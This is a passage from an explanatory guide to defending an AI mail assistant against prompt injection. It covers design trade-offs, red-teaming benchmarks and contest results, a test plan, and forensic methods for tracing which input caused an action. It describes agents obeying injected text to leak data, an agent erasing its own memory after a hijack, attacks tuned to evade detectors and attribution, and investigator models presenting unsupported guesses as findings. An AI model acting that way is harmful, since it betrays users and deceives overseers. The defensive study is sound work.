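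A trojaned tool acts after the policy check, so it can still add a hidden recipient, as postmark-mcp did. In Microsoft's design, tool servers can also supply the labels, so a trojaned server could mark a stranger's email as trusted. The policies therefore do not replace the vetting procedure described earlier. They are more useful against a trojaned model, because it has to put the extra recipient in the tool call, where the policy can check it. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe calls even when the plan is corrupt.

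### Whether strict separation makes an assistant useless

People want an assistant partly because it can read a message and work out what to do next. If the supplier has asked about Thursday and the employee says only "answer the supplier", a planner that cannot see the mail has no basis for choosing whether to check a delivery calendar, look up a price or open a complaint. Foerster and colleagues regard such tasks, in which untrusted data determines the steps, as a basic limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks in the rerun, which suggests how much help a user might lose.

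Supporters can reasonably defend these designs for routine work. Most office tasks in AgentDojo had steps that a planner could settle in advance, and the reading model could choose from a short list, such as "delivery change", "price request" or "other", without passing any free text to the planner. The loss in performance has also tended to shrink as models improve. Foerster and colleagues adapted the approach to assistants that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, because the planner has to prepare for many more possibilities. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, which is an achievement but still a large loss.

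The reply is weaker for the common request "send the customer the information they asked for". The plan is to read the message, search the mailbox and answer, but the customer's message determines what the assistant searches for. The assistant would therefore also find and send a contract to an attacker who asked for one. Labels cannot settle this either, because the employee wants to give the customer something the customer could not read before, which is what a policy against leaks exists to prevent. Somebody has to decide whether this customer should have this document, even if models improve.

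### Two configurations for the employee's assistant

The company could set up the assistant in either of the ways below. Both remove the web-fetching tool and block outside images. An employee who needs web research can use a separate assistant with no access to the mailbox.

| | Drafts only | Planned sending |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | One model reads the mail and writes drafts. The employee sends them. | A planner sees only the request, and a model without tools reads the mail. Software checks labels before each action. |
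| Tools | Search mail, open mail, read contacts, save a draft | The same, plus replying to approved addresses and passing tasks to the second model as an order number and a date |
| What it blocks | Sending without the employee, leaks through web requests, and direct spread to the second model | New tool calls started by an email, messages to unapproved addresses, and private text from other threads in a reply |
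| What can still go wrong | The employee sends an altered draft or believes a false summary. | An approved contact receives a false statement, or the employee believes a false summary. |
| Work it gives up | Replies while the employee is away, and updates through the second model | Open-ended requests such as "do what this email asks", and automatic replies to new contacts |
| Effort to set up | Low | High, because someone has to label the tools and write and maintain the policies |

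The company can enforce the first configuration through Outlook's permissions but, as explained earlier, not through Gmail's.

With drafts only, the employee can say "answer the supplier", and the model can read the supplier's question and propose a reply. The employee then checks the date and the recipient and presses "send". With planned sending, the employee has to say that Thursday is fine, or the company has to prepare a procedure for delivery changes. The assistant can then send the reply and pass the new date to the second model without further help.

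Drafts only is the better choice for an employee who answers a few outside messages a day. It adds a few seconds per message, and the company can set it up with existing products. Planned sending makes more sense for an order desk that handles hundreds of similar requests, where nobody could review every draft carefully and the staff can describe the permitted replies in advance. Even there, the company should not let the assistant handle changes to payment details automatically.

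## Testing whether the defences work

Whichever configuration the company chooses, it should have people attack the assistant before connecting it to a real mailbox. The result will depend heavily on how they do it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that none of a fixed set of attacks got past the detector PIGuard. When they revised the hostile text after each attempt, 28% of attacks on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave their attack program more information about the detector and reached 71%. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so the three figures aren't directly comparable, but the first result alone would have made PIGuard look close to perfect.

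### What to settle before the first attack

The testers should write down four things in advance, because changing any of them later changes what the score means.

**The attacker's goal** has to be an event that somebody can check. "Compromise the assistant" is too vague, so a test could instead use "get the contract price to an address outside the company", which testers can confirm from the mail log.

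**What the attacker knows** can range from everything to almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, one who sees the model's scores for each possible output, and one who sees only the final output. A stranger who emails the employee may see even less, perhaps only whether a reply arrives. The testers should still assume that this stranger knows which defences the company uses, since suppliers describe them publicly. MELON, for example, is a detector that runs the model a second time without the user's real request and compares the tool calls. An automated attack on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

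Testers need to limit the number of attempts the attacker gets at each goal, and decide whether to count every attempt or every goal the attacker reaches at least once.

**Adaptation** means the attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. A test that replays a fixed list of hostile emails is easy to run and repeat, but it shows only how the assistant handles those emails.

### Attack success and completed work

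The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Suppose testers send ten hostile emails for each of 20 goals, and six of the 200 emails succeed. The success rate per email is 3%. If those six emails cover four different goals, the attacker has reached 20% of the goals. A supplier could accurately publish either figure.

An assistant that ignores all mail would have an attack success rate of zero, so the test should also measure the share of legitimate requests that the assistant completes with no attack present, often called clean utility. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and another detector, ProtectAI, reduced clean utility by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed harmless text that the assistant needed.

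The same study shows why testers should also run the attacks with the defence switched off. With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, so a defence could add almost no protection against them. DRIFT, a defence that limits the assistant to a plan based on the user's request, nevertheless lowered the share of tasks completed on that model by about a third, from 70.2% to 45.6%.

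### AgentDojo, the older standard

Many of the results in earlier sections come from AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. Version 1.2.2 has 949 such pairs, according to *AutoPI* (2026), so scores from different versions may not match.

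AgentDojo hides hostile text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email, and then lets the assistant work. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether a message was sent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids relying on another language model's judgement. AgentDojo also gives the assistant each harmful task openly, as a request from the user. If the assistant cannot do the task even then, a failed injection is not evidence that its defences work.

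AgentDojo describes its attacks as relatively simple and predicts that others will add stronger ones. Many developers kept testing their defences against the original attacks, which is partly why published attack success rates became so low.

### A contest against a defended mail assistant

The test closest to the employee's situation is LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft and others ran between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different texts.

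Each participant wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant could search mail and send it. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular text to a particular address. The contest had four levels, and on the fourth the message the assistant sent also had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Participants knew which defences they faced, were not penalised for failed attempts and learned which of these steps each email had completed, but they never saw the model's answer.

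The assistant ran on either Microsoft's open model Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers tested four defences, separately and together: spotlighting; Prompt Shield, a Microsoft text classifier; TaskTracker, a detector that reads a model's internal activity; and a second language model that checked emails for attacks.

In the first phase, under 1% of about 371,000 submissions succeeded completely. The approximate figures for the emails that reached the model show what stopped the rest:

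| | Emails the defences missed | Emails the defences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the send tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| Address and text were both correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Detection therefore stopped most of the emails that would otherwise have worked. It also forced attackers to compromise, because the wording that got past the defences was less likely to make the model act.

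The figure of under 1% is a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker because it includes every failed experiment. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many of the teams that attempted each challenge eventually solved it. On the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the classifier and 506 before first beating the judge. The number of submissions varied greatly, but an attacker with a script could send that many emails in an afternoon.

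For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Over about five weeks, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on, even though 110 new teams took part. This is good evidence for using several defences together, but it does not show which improvement helped, because the organisers introduced them all at once.

When Phi-3 had more than two emails to read, almost no attack on it got past spotlighting, but probably not because the defence worked as intended. The organisers suspect that the model could not handle the altered formatting. If so, it may have been failing to process ordinary emails too.

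Attacks from the contest also succeeded far more often than those in older tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the contest attacks on models that had not been part of it. GPT-5 made the unauthorised call in 22.8% of cases, although its attack success rate in earlier tests of agents had been at most 0.2%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, made the call in 32% of cases, although its rate in earlier tests had been under 5%. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. Without revision, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. All these models are now old, and the contest covered only one action, sending an email.

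### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

In each automated attack, a program repeatedly writes hostile texts, tries them, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwich prompting, while this method succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a version of Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notices, so a detector could block them only by also blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

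People did even better than the automated search. The researchers ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On the contest scenarios used for comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These are worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when testing detectors, they gave the attack program the detector's confidence score for each text. Someone emailing the employee would have neither advantage. All 12 defences try to stop the model from following injected instructions or to detect the attack. Unlike CaMeL, none of them restricts what the model can do once it has been fooled, so the study is not evidence against that approach.

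AutoDojo gives its attacker much less information. The attacker is told only how often its text succeeded, not which defence is in place. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviews the best attempts so far, suggests why the others failed and writes a new one. It gets six rounds per goal. The text also has to work for several different user requests, because a real attacker can't know what the employee will ask.

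Even this modest attacker succeeded much more often than the fixed attacks against most of the defences that had seemed strong. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI. Against DRIFT, which also limits the assistant's actions, it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent, which restricts tool calls, and ROPE, which checks where the values in a call came from, reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Others need to confirm the ROPE result, since Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE.

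Ma and colleagues also grouped the results by how much the user's request left open. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and every detail, and 54.2% when it left the choice of action to the content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The hostile text can then look like another item on the list, so a filter that searches for commands has nothing to detect. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every type of request.

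If a company tests only requests like "tell the supplier Thursday is fine", its defences will therefore do better in the test than in employees' daily use. The test also needs to include requests such as "answer the supplier" and "deal with today's mail".

### Published scores for leading models

AI developers publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. The figures below, all from 2026, were reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6 Sol.

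| Model | What the test covered | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 tries, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 try, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 tries, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 tries, safeguards on | 57.1% |
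| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test by the security company Gray Swan | 15 tries | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection | Average over attack attempts | 3.77% |

The models in the table can't be ranked by safety, because the tests used different attacks, tasks and numbers of tries. Opus 4.6 alone scored from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the test conditions. The Gray Swan result can, however, be compared with that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 5.5% on the same test.

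All three models have successors, and their scores do not carry over to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. A company choosing one of these should read the injection results in that model's latest system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on them under robustness. The company should check how many tries the attacks were given, whether they adapted, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the test included email. A safeguard that runs only in the developer's own product may be missing when another company connects to the same model.

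Results may become easier to compare. *AutoPI* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the same benchmark in their own reports, and that an open-source release, IPI Arena, is available. Two scores on the benchmark would still be comparable only if the tests used the same number of tries and the same safeguards.

### What a score of zero can prove

Suppose the company sends its assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of tries approximates this upper limit.

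By the same rule, zero successes in the 720 attempts Anthropic reported for its coding tool would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and zero in 129 browser scenarios with a rate of up to about 2.3%.

Small rates matter because strangers can send a lot of email. If each hostile message has a 0.1% chance of success and 1,000 arrive, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

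1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

If 1% of attack emails succeeded, a rate the test with 300 emails could not exclude, at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attack emails would have no more than a 5% chance of causing a breach, the company would need to test about 58,000 without a single success. Few companies could run that test, which is another reason to limit what the assistant can do after an attack succeeds.

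### Why attackers' tries are not independent

Both calculations assume that each email has the same, independent chance of success. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 don't fit that assumption. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries and passed 99% by 25, but it took 200 tries to reach 78.6%. Some attacks probably work quickly in some situations and almost never in others, so repeating them adds less than the formula predicts.

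The risk is higher when an attacker learns from failure. The teams in LLMail-Inject that beat the judge after hundreds of attempts had used those attempts to learn what it would accept. They could then adapt a working text for other levels. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean either that every message has a tiny chance of working or that one message in 1,000 works nearly every time. An attacker who finds that message can likewise reuse it on every employee with the same assistant.

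The 63% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to many unrelated strangers trying once each, but a poor guide to one persistent attacker or a mass mailing of identical text.

The same problem affects the company's own test. Three hundred versions of one template are closer to a single try than to 300, so the company should not apply the 1% limit to them. Sending each text several times is still useful, because it may fail once and work the next time, but the testers should report the repeats separately.

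### A test plan for the employee's assistant

The company should build a copy of the assistant with the same model, instructions, tools and safeguards as the real one. It should connect the copy to a test mailbox of invented messages, including a request from a fictional supplier. The contacts, web server, order database and second model should also be test versions. Mail must not be able to leave this environment, particularly if a tester tries self-replicating text.

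Each private thread contains a dummy secret, such as a contract price that appears nowhere else. If the number later turns up in an outgoing message, the testers know which thread it came from. They then set a success condition for each tool:

| Tool | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Search and open mail | A dummy secret from a thread unrelated to the request appears in a summary, a draft or another tool call |
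| Read contacts | Details of a contact the request did not involve appear in a message or web request |
| Fetch web pages | The test server receives a request for a page that the task did not need, or an address containing a dummy secret |
| Send mail or save a draft | The message has an unrequested recipient, contains a dummy secret or gives false payment details |
| Pass a task to the second model | The test database changes in a way the employee did not request |

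If the company has removed a tool, the testers should confirm that the assistant can no longer perform the action that tool allowed. False summaries need a separate test condition because they require no extra tool. The attack succeeds if the summary repeats the attacker's false statement as fact or leaves out a message the attacker wanted hidden. In the drafts-only configuration, an altered draft also counts as a successful attack, even though the employee might notice it.

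Testers should take the results from the mail service, the web server and the database, since the assistant might not report what it has done. They should also search for disguised secrets, such as a price written out in words.

The first round uses no attacks. The testers make perhaps 50 ordinary requests, from exact instructions to open-ended ones, and record how many the assistant completes. Some of the test mail should contain legitimate instructions, such as a supplier asking for a form by Friday, to show whether a detector blocks normal business.

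The second round replays known attacks, including some from the LLMail-Inject collection, with the safeguards off and then on. In the third, people who know the defences try to defeat them, revising their emails after each failure and using an automated tool if the company has one. The contest suggests allowing at least several hundred tries for each goal.

The meaning of a successful attack depends on the defence being tested. A detector will miss some attacks, so its miss rate matters, as does the number of legitimate messages it blocks. A recipient allow-list should stop every message to an unapproved address, so even one that gets through reveals a fault that has to be fixed before the assistant goes into use.

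The company should repeat the test whenever the model, a tool, the system instructions or a policy changes, and ask its supplier to announce model updates in advance. The collection of attacks to replay should include every one that has ever worked. Each repeat should also include the ordinary requests from the first round and new attacks attempted by people, since a new model may resist all the old attacks and still be vulnerable to a new one.

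## Finding which input or component caused an action

Suppose the employee opens the Sent folder and finds a message, sent on Tuesday to an unknown address, that disclosed the price in a confidential contract. The employee does not remember sending it. The assistant may have sent it, since it had permission to send mail without approval, but that permission does not explain why it would.

Causal attribution means finding which input or component led to the message. Investigators can do this without identifying the attacker. The company needs this answer first, to decide whether to delete an email, remove a tool or replace a token.

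### Five possible causes

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The user sent the message or asked for it | A matching request to the assistant, or a message sent from the employee's ordinary mail program | The employee's requests; the mail service's log of which application sent each message |
| The model made a mistake | A matching tool call, but no request for it and no hostile text in what the model read | The full context the model saw |
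| Injected text misled the model | An instruction in the context that matches the act, which stops when somebody removes the instruction | The full context, with the source of each passage |
| A trojaned component acted | For a tool, a difference between the tool call and the message sent; for a model, a recipient who appears nowhere in the context | Tool calls with all their arguments; the mail service's log; component versions |
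| A thief used a stolen token | A sent message with no matching tool call, perhaps from an unfamiliar network | Every use of the token, with its time and network address |

Two causes can also work together. A trojaned tool may steal the token that a thief later uses, and an injection may succeed because the employee's request was vague.

Model error deserves as much attention as the attacks. In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 logs of agents that had not encountered a prompt injection. Of the 394 steps they could assess, 25 departed from what the user had asked for.

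### Records that must exist before the incident

The most useful record is the full context exactly as the application sent it to the model on each call, including any hidden text. Each passage needs a label identifying its source, such as a message identifier or a web address with the time of retrieval. The application should also save every tool call with its arguments and result, and the model's written reasoning if the supplier provides it.

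Component records should give the exact version of the model, any adapter, and each tool and skill, because a component can become malicious without changing its name, as postmark-mcp did. The mail service's log is valuable because a trojaned tool on the company's computer cannot easily rewrite it.

The assistant must not be able to change any of these records. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a hostile web page made an agent register an attacker's access key for a code repository and then clear its own working memory.

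The drawback of keeping all this is that the saved contexts are a second copy of the employee's mail. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a court request could extend to files an assistant opened only briefly. A company should therefore restrict who can read the saved contexts and set a deletion date late enough to allow for breaches that nobody notices for months.

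### Why an ordinary audit log is not enough

An audit log typically lists an account, an action and a time. The assistant uses the employee's token, so the log records the employee as the actor whichever of the five causes produced the action. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The log entry is the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document induced it.

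According to Microsoft, each Copilot record lists the user, the files and emails that Copilot opened, and the versions of the model, agent and plugins. It also marks any resource in which Microsoft detected an injection. But it identifies the user's prompt and Copilot's response only by number. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* explains that investigators have to get the text from a separate service, such as Microsoft's eDiscovery tool. Microsoft (2026) published the playbook in June to help security teams reconstruct what happened from these records.

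The playbook treats a warning flag as a possible sign of attack, not confirmation. The absence of a flag doesn't rule out an attack either, since Aim's EchoLeak message passed Microsoft's classifier. The playbook also includes a query to find agents that people can use without logging in, because their actions are harder to link to a named user. For assistants made by other companies, Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days, and only if the customer has turned on paid logging.

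Even a good log may only point to evidence that no longer exists. The attacker can change a web page after the assistant has read it, and someone may have deleted the malicious email.

Rerunning the request may not settle the matter either, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If an injection works 20% of the time, there is a 64% chance that two reruns will both fail to repeat the action, and about a 1% chance that 20 reruns will all fail. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, had this problem when they tried to test whether removing a suspect input would prevent an unauthorised action. They ran their one suitable case twice with the input and twice without. The action did not recur in any of the four runs, so they learned nothing about the input's effect.

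### The gap in Copilot's audit log

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this gap deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without leaving the usual log entry. Korman found the gap by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, so ordinary users had probably caused it by accident too.

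Microsoft rated the logging flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros then tried a similar request and found that the log listed the file, as it should. Microsoft did not assign the flaw a public vulnerability number, and told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury of Zenity had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

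The fix did not fill in the old records, so a company investigating events before 18 August 2025 can't conclude from a missing entry that Copilot did not open a file. An injected email might also have been able to exploit the gap, since Aim's message had already made Copilot leave out a reference to its source. However, Pistachio reported only requests typed by a user.

Logs may have other gaps. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log some changes to agents' settings that Microsoft had listed as logged. A company can test its own logging by having the assistant open a marked file and send a test message, then checking whether both actions appear in the logs.

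### Scoring parts of the context

If the company has the full context, it can look for the passage that caused the model's output. One method is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the model becomes less likely to produce the same output. This fails when an attacker has planted several copies of an instruction, because the remaining copies still work. Testing each passage alone is quick and works well when there are copies, but it misses instructions that work only in combination.

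*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by testing groups of passages. It divides the context into groups and measures how much each group raises the probability of the output when combined with various others. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until a few single passages remain, usually five.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. For each passage, it averages the weights of the five tokens that received the most attention. It repeats this on 30 random selections from the context, because several hostile passages would otherwise share the attention, making each look less important.

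The researchers tested both methods with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the same three collections of long documents: questions about Wikipedia articles (MuSiQue), questions about stories (NarrativeQA) and meeting summaries (QMSum). The average document length ranged from about 10,600 to 18,400 words across the collections, and the researchers inserted a hostile instruction five times in each document.

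| Method | Share of chosen passages that were hostile | Share of hostile passages found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 17–21% | 13–18% | 182–464 |
| Test each passage alone | 94–98% | 77–83% | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 |

The middle column understates how well the better methods performed, because each could choose only five passages, and when an instruction ran across two passages, both counted as hostile.

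The table also overstates how well testing each passage alone works. When the researchers split an attack between two texts that had to work together, this method found only 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. In a later comparison, AttnTrace matched TracLLM on such attacks and took about a twentieth of the time.

AttnTrace needs attention weights, which suppliers of commercial models do not provide. The researchers therefore used Llama as a stand-in to trace outputs from other models, including GPT-5. To check the result, they removed the five passages AttnTrace had chosen and ran GPT-5 again. The attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero. An investigator should run the same check, because attention in one model is only indirect evidence about another.

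Both methods rank the passages that contributed most to an output, but neither can show that a passage is hostile. Each would return five passages even if nothing were wrong, and the top one might be the contract that contained the price. Both methods also examine only the context. If a trojan in the model's weights caused the message, they might highlight the words that triggered it, but could not show that the weights were the cause.

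### Rebuilding a chain of actions

An injection may cause several actions, mixed in with the work the user requested. In the example from Yao and colleagues, an auditor might notice only that the agent had cleared its memory. The call that cleared the memory uses no data from the earlier calls, so a tool that traces data from step to step would not connect it to the attacker's access key.

Yao and colleagues' tool, AgentTracer, works backwards from a suspicious tool call:

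1. It finds the user's most recent request before the call and takes the part of the log between them.
2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which earlier result led to each call, and connects them in a graph.
3. It lists what the request permits, including steps the user did not mention, such as opening a file before sending it.
4. It marks each call whose action, target or details fall outside that list.
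5. It follows the marked calls back to where they began. If they began with outside content, it reports an injection and the log line where the content entered. Otherwise it does not blame an injection, since the agent may simply have misunderstood.

The researchers tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks from two public collections, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, mixed with five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. It found the exact line where the hostile text entered in 94.17% of cases. It recovered about 90% of the attackers' tool calls, and 93.56% of the calls in its reconstructed chains belonged to the attack. The paper gives no running time in seconds, but it reports that having a model analyse the complete history took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens than AgentTracer.

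All the suspicious calls in those tests came from injections, so the results don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly blame an injection for a model's mistake. In a separate test without attacks, it wrongly marked 3.52% of legitimate steps. This is somewhat reassuring, because one wrongly marked step is not enough for it to report an injection.

AgentTracer also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which many products do not save. When the researchers connected calls only by their order in time, it found the entry point in 74% of cases, compared with 91% for the full version on the same logs. Tracing an attack that entered through a saved memory would also require searching earlier sessions. AgentTracer found the entry point in over 85% of 45 such cases, but the researchers consider that sample too small to generalise from.

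### When the attacker tries to mislead the investigation

An attacker who expects an investigation can write text to mislead it, most easily when investigators ask the model which passages it relied on. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o, using passages that contained false information. GPT-4o identified 78% to 88% of the planted passages, depending on the collection. When each planted passage also contained a request not to cite it, this fell to between 37% and 55%.

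AttnTrace was harder to evade. The researchers searched by computer for hostile text that would control the model's answer while receiving little of the model's attention. They let the attacker target the one layer of the model that AttnTrace would examine. AttnTrace still identified the text in every successful attack. Text seems to control an output only when the model gives it attention, which makes this kind of evasion difficult.

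Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces was more effective. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces when it selected five passages, and 88% to 98% when it selected ten. More than half of the ten were harmless, so an investigator would have more to read.

The published tests of AgentTracer did not include an attacker who tried to mislead it. An injection might make an agent write down an innocent reason for a harmful call. AgentTracer checks the agent's reasoning against the calls it made, which would expose an invented action but not necessarily a false reason. A language model also does some of the analysis, and the logs it reads contain the attacker's text, which could mislead it.

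### Using a model as the investigator

A company might simply give the logs to a capable model and ask what happened. Yao and colleagues tried this with two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, both running on the same model as AgentTracer. Codex found the entry point in 70% of cases and OpenClaw in 69%, but only about half of the calls in the chains they reconstructed belonged to the attack, though a stronger model might do better.

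Yun and colleagues found a problem that a stronger model might not solve. They took 64 cases from AgentDojo's simulated bank in which agents had noted the inputs behind each action with short labels such as "in-3". For each case, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna which earlier record the agent had cited for a value such as an account number. In some tests, they withheld the table that linked labels to records.

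In 28 cases, the question was impossible to answer without that table, so the correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet named a source in 26 of these cases, and 22 of its answers matched the complete records. Luna named a source in 21, and 12 of its answers matched. If the researchers had checked only whether the answers matched, they would have counted most of Sonnet's guesses as correct, even though the available evidence didn't support them.

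The guesses were often reasonable, since the account number might appear in only one earlier document. But an investigator who reports a guess as a finding may be wrong in the next case and has no way to tell. Agreement between models does not help much, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct answer without the evidence for it.

With the table, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21, but both still made mistakes. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly, with or without the table, because it declined to answer when a link was missing.

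The study covered one simulated bank and two models, and it did not test human investigators, who may also guess. Its results still suggest dividing the work between a model and ordinary software. The model can search thousands of log entries and propose an explanation, but it should name the records that support each finding, and the software should check those links wherever it can. The model must be allowed to answer "unresolved". Even a confirmed citation shows only which source the agent named, which may not be what made it act. Because the investigating model will read hostile text, it should have no tools for sending or changing anything.

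### Investigating the message in the Sent folder

The company should first revoke the assistant's access token so that it can't send more mail, then copy the mailbox, the logs and the assistant's saved memories. The steps below start with the quickest checks, and the findings in them are invented.

1. **Identify the application that sent the message.** If the mail service's log lists the employee's ordinary mail program, the assistant was not involved, and the investigation turns to the employee and anyone who could log in to the account. In this case, the log lists the assistant's token.
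2. **Look for a matching tool call.** If there is none, a thief may have used the token or a trojaned component may have sent mail by itself. An unfamiliar network address would suggest a thief, and the address of the assistant's own server would suggest a component. Here, the assistant's log has a matching call at the same minute, and the request came from the usual server. That makes a stolen token very unlikely.
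3. **Compare the call with the message sent.** An added recipient or altered text would point to the mail tool. A company that uses an API router would also need the model provider's record of the call, because the router could have changed it before the application logged it. The call and the message match, and this company has no router.
4. **Read the employee's request.** If the employee had asked the assistant to send the price to this address, the user would be the cause. A request such as "send the customer the information they asked for" would be harder to judge, because the employee had let an email decide what to send. The employee had asked only for a summary of the day's mail, which rules out a deliberate request.
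5. **Search the saved context for the unknown address.** The search should cover hidden text, tool descriptions and memories. An address in a tool description would point to a trojaned tool, and one in a memory would lead back to the session that saved it. The investigator finds the address in a web page that the assistant opened from a newsletter, beside an instruction to send the contract price there. The live page no longer contains the instruction, so only the saved copy reveals it.
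6. **Rerun the request with and without the instruction.** The investigator uses a test copy with the same model version and no route to real mailboxes. The assistant sends the price in 13 of 20 runs with the instruction and in none of 20 without it. This is strong evidence that the injected text caused the message.

If step 5 had found nothing, the remaining explanations would have been a model error or a trojaned model. The unknown address would then be the best clue, because a model that makes an ordinary mistake is more likely to choose the wrong contact than to produce a working address that appears nowhere in its context. A company that runs its own model could repeat the request on a clean copy, or with any adapter switched off, and see whether the behaviour disappears. A company that rents a commercial model would have to ask the supplier to investigate. If no version repeats the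 act, the investigator cannot tell the two explanations apart from the records and should report the cause as unresolved.

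## Finding who was behind a breach that affects many organisations

The investigator of the leaked contract price established that an instruction on a web page had caused the message, but not who had written the instruction. Finding the person or group behind an attack is called actor attribution. The company can repair its own systems without knowing who the attacker is, but the police will need to know, and the information may help other victims of the same attacker.

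### Why the cause does not name the attacker

The text of an instruction doesn't show who wrote it, and the people who look responsible may be victims too. The website's owner may have written the instruction, but somebody else could have broken into the site or left the text in a comment. The newsletter that linked to the page may come from an honest publisher. The mailbox that received the price may belong to a person whose account the attacker had taken over.

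The records that could tell them apart belong to different companies:

| Who holds the record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The mail service | Which account and application sent a message, and from which network address | Why the assistant sent it |
| The assistant's maker | What the model read and which tools it called | Who wrote the text that the model read |
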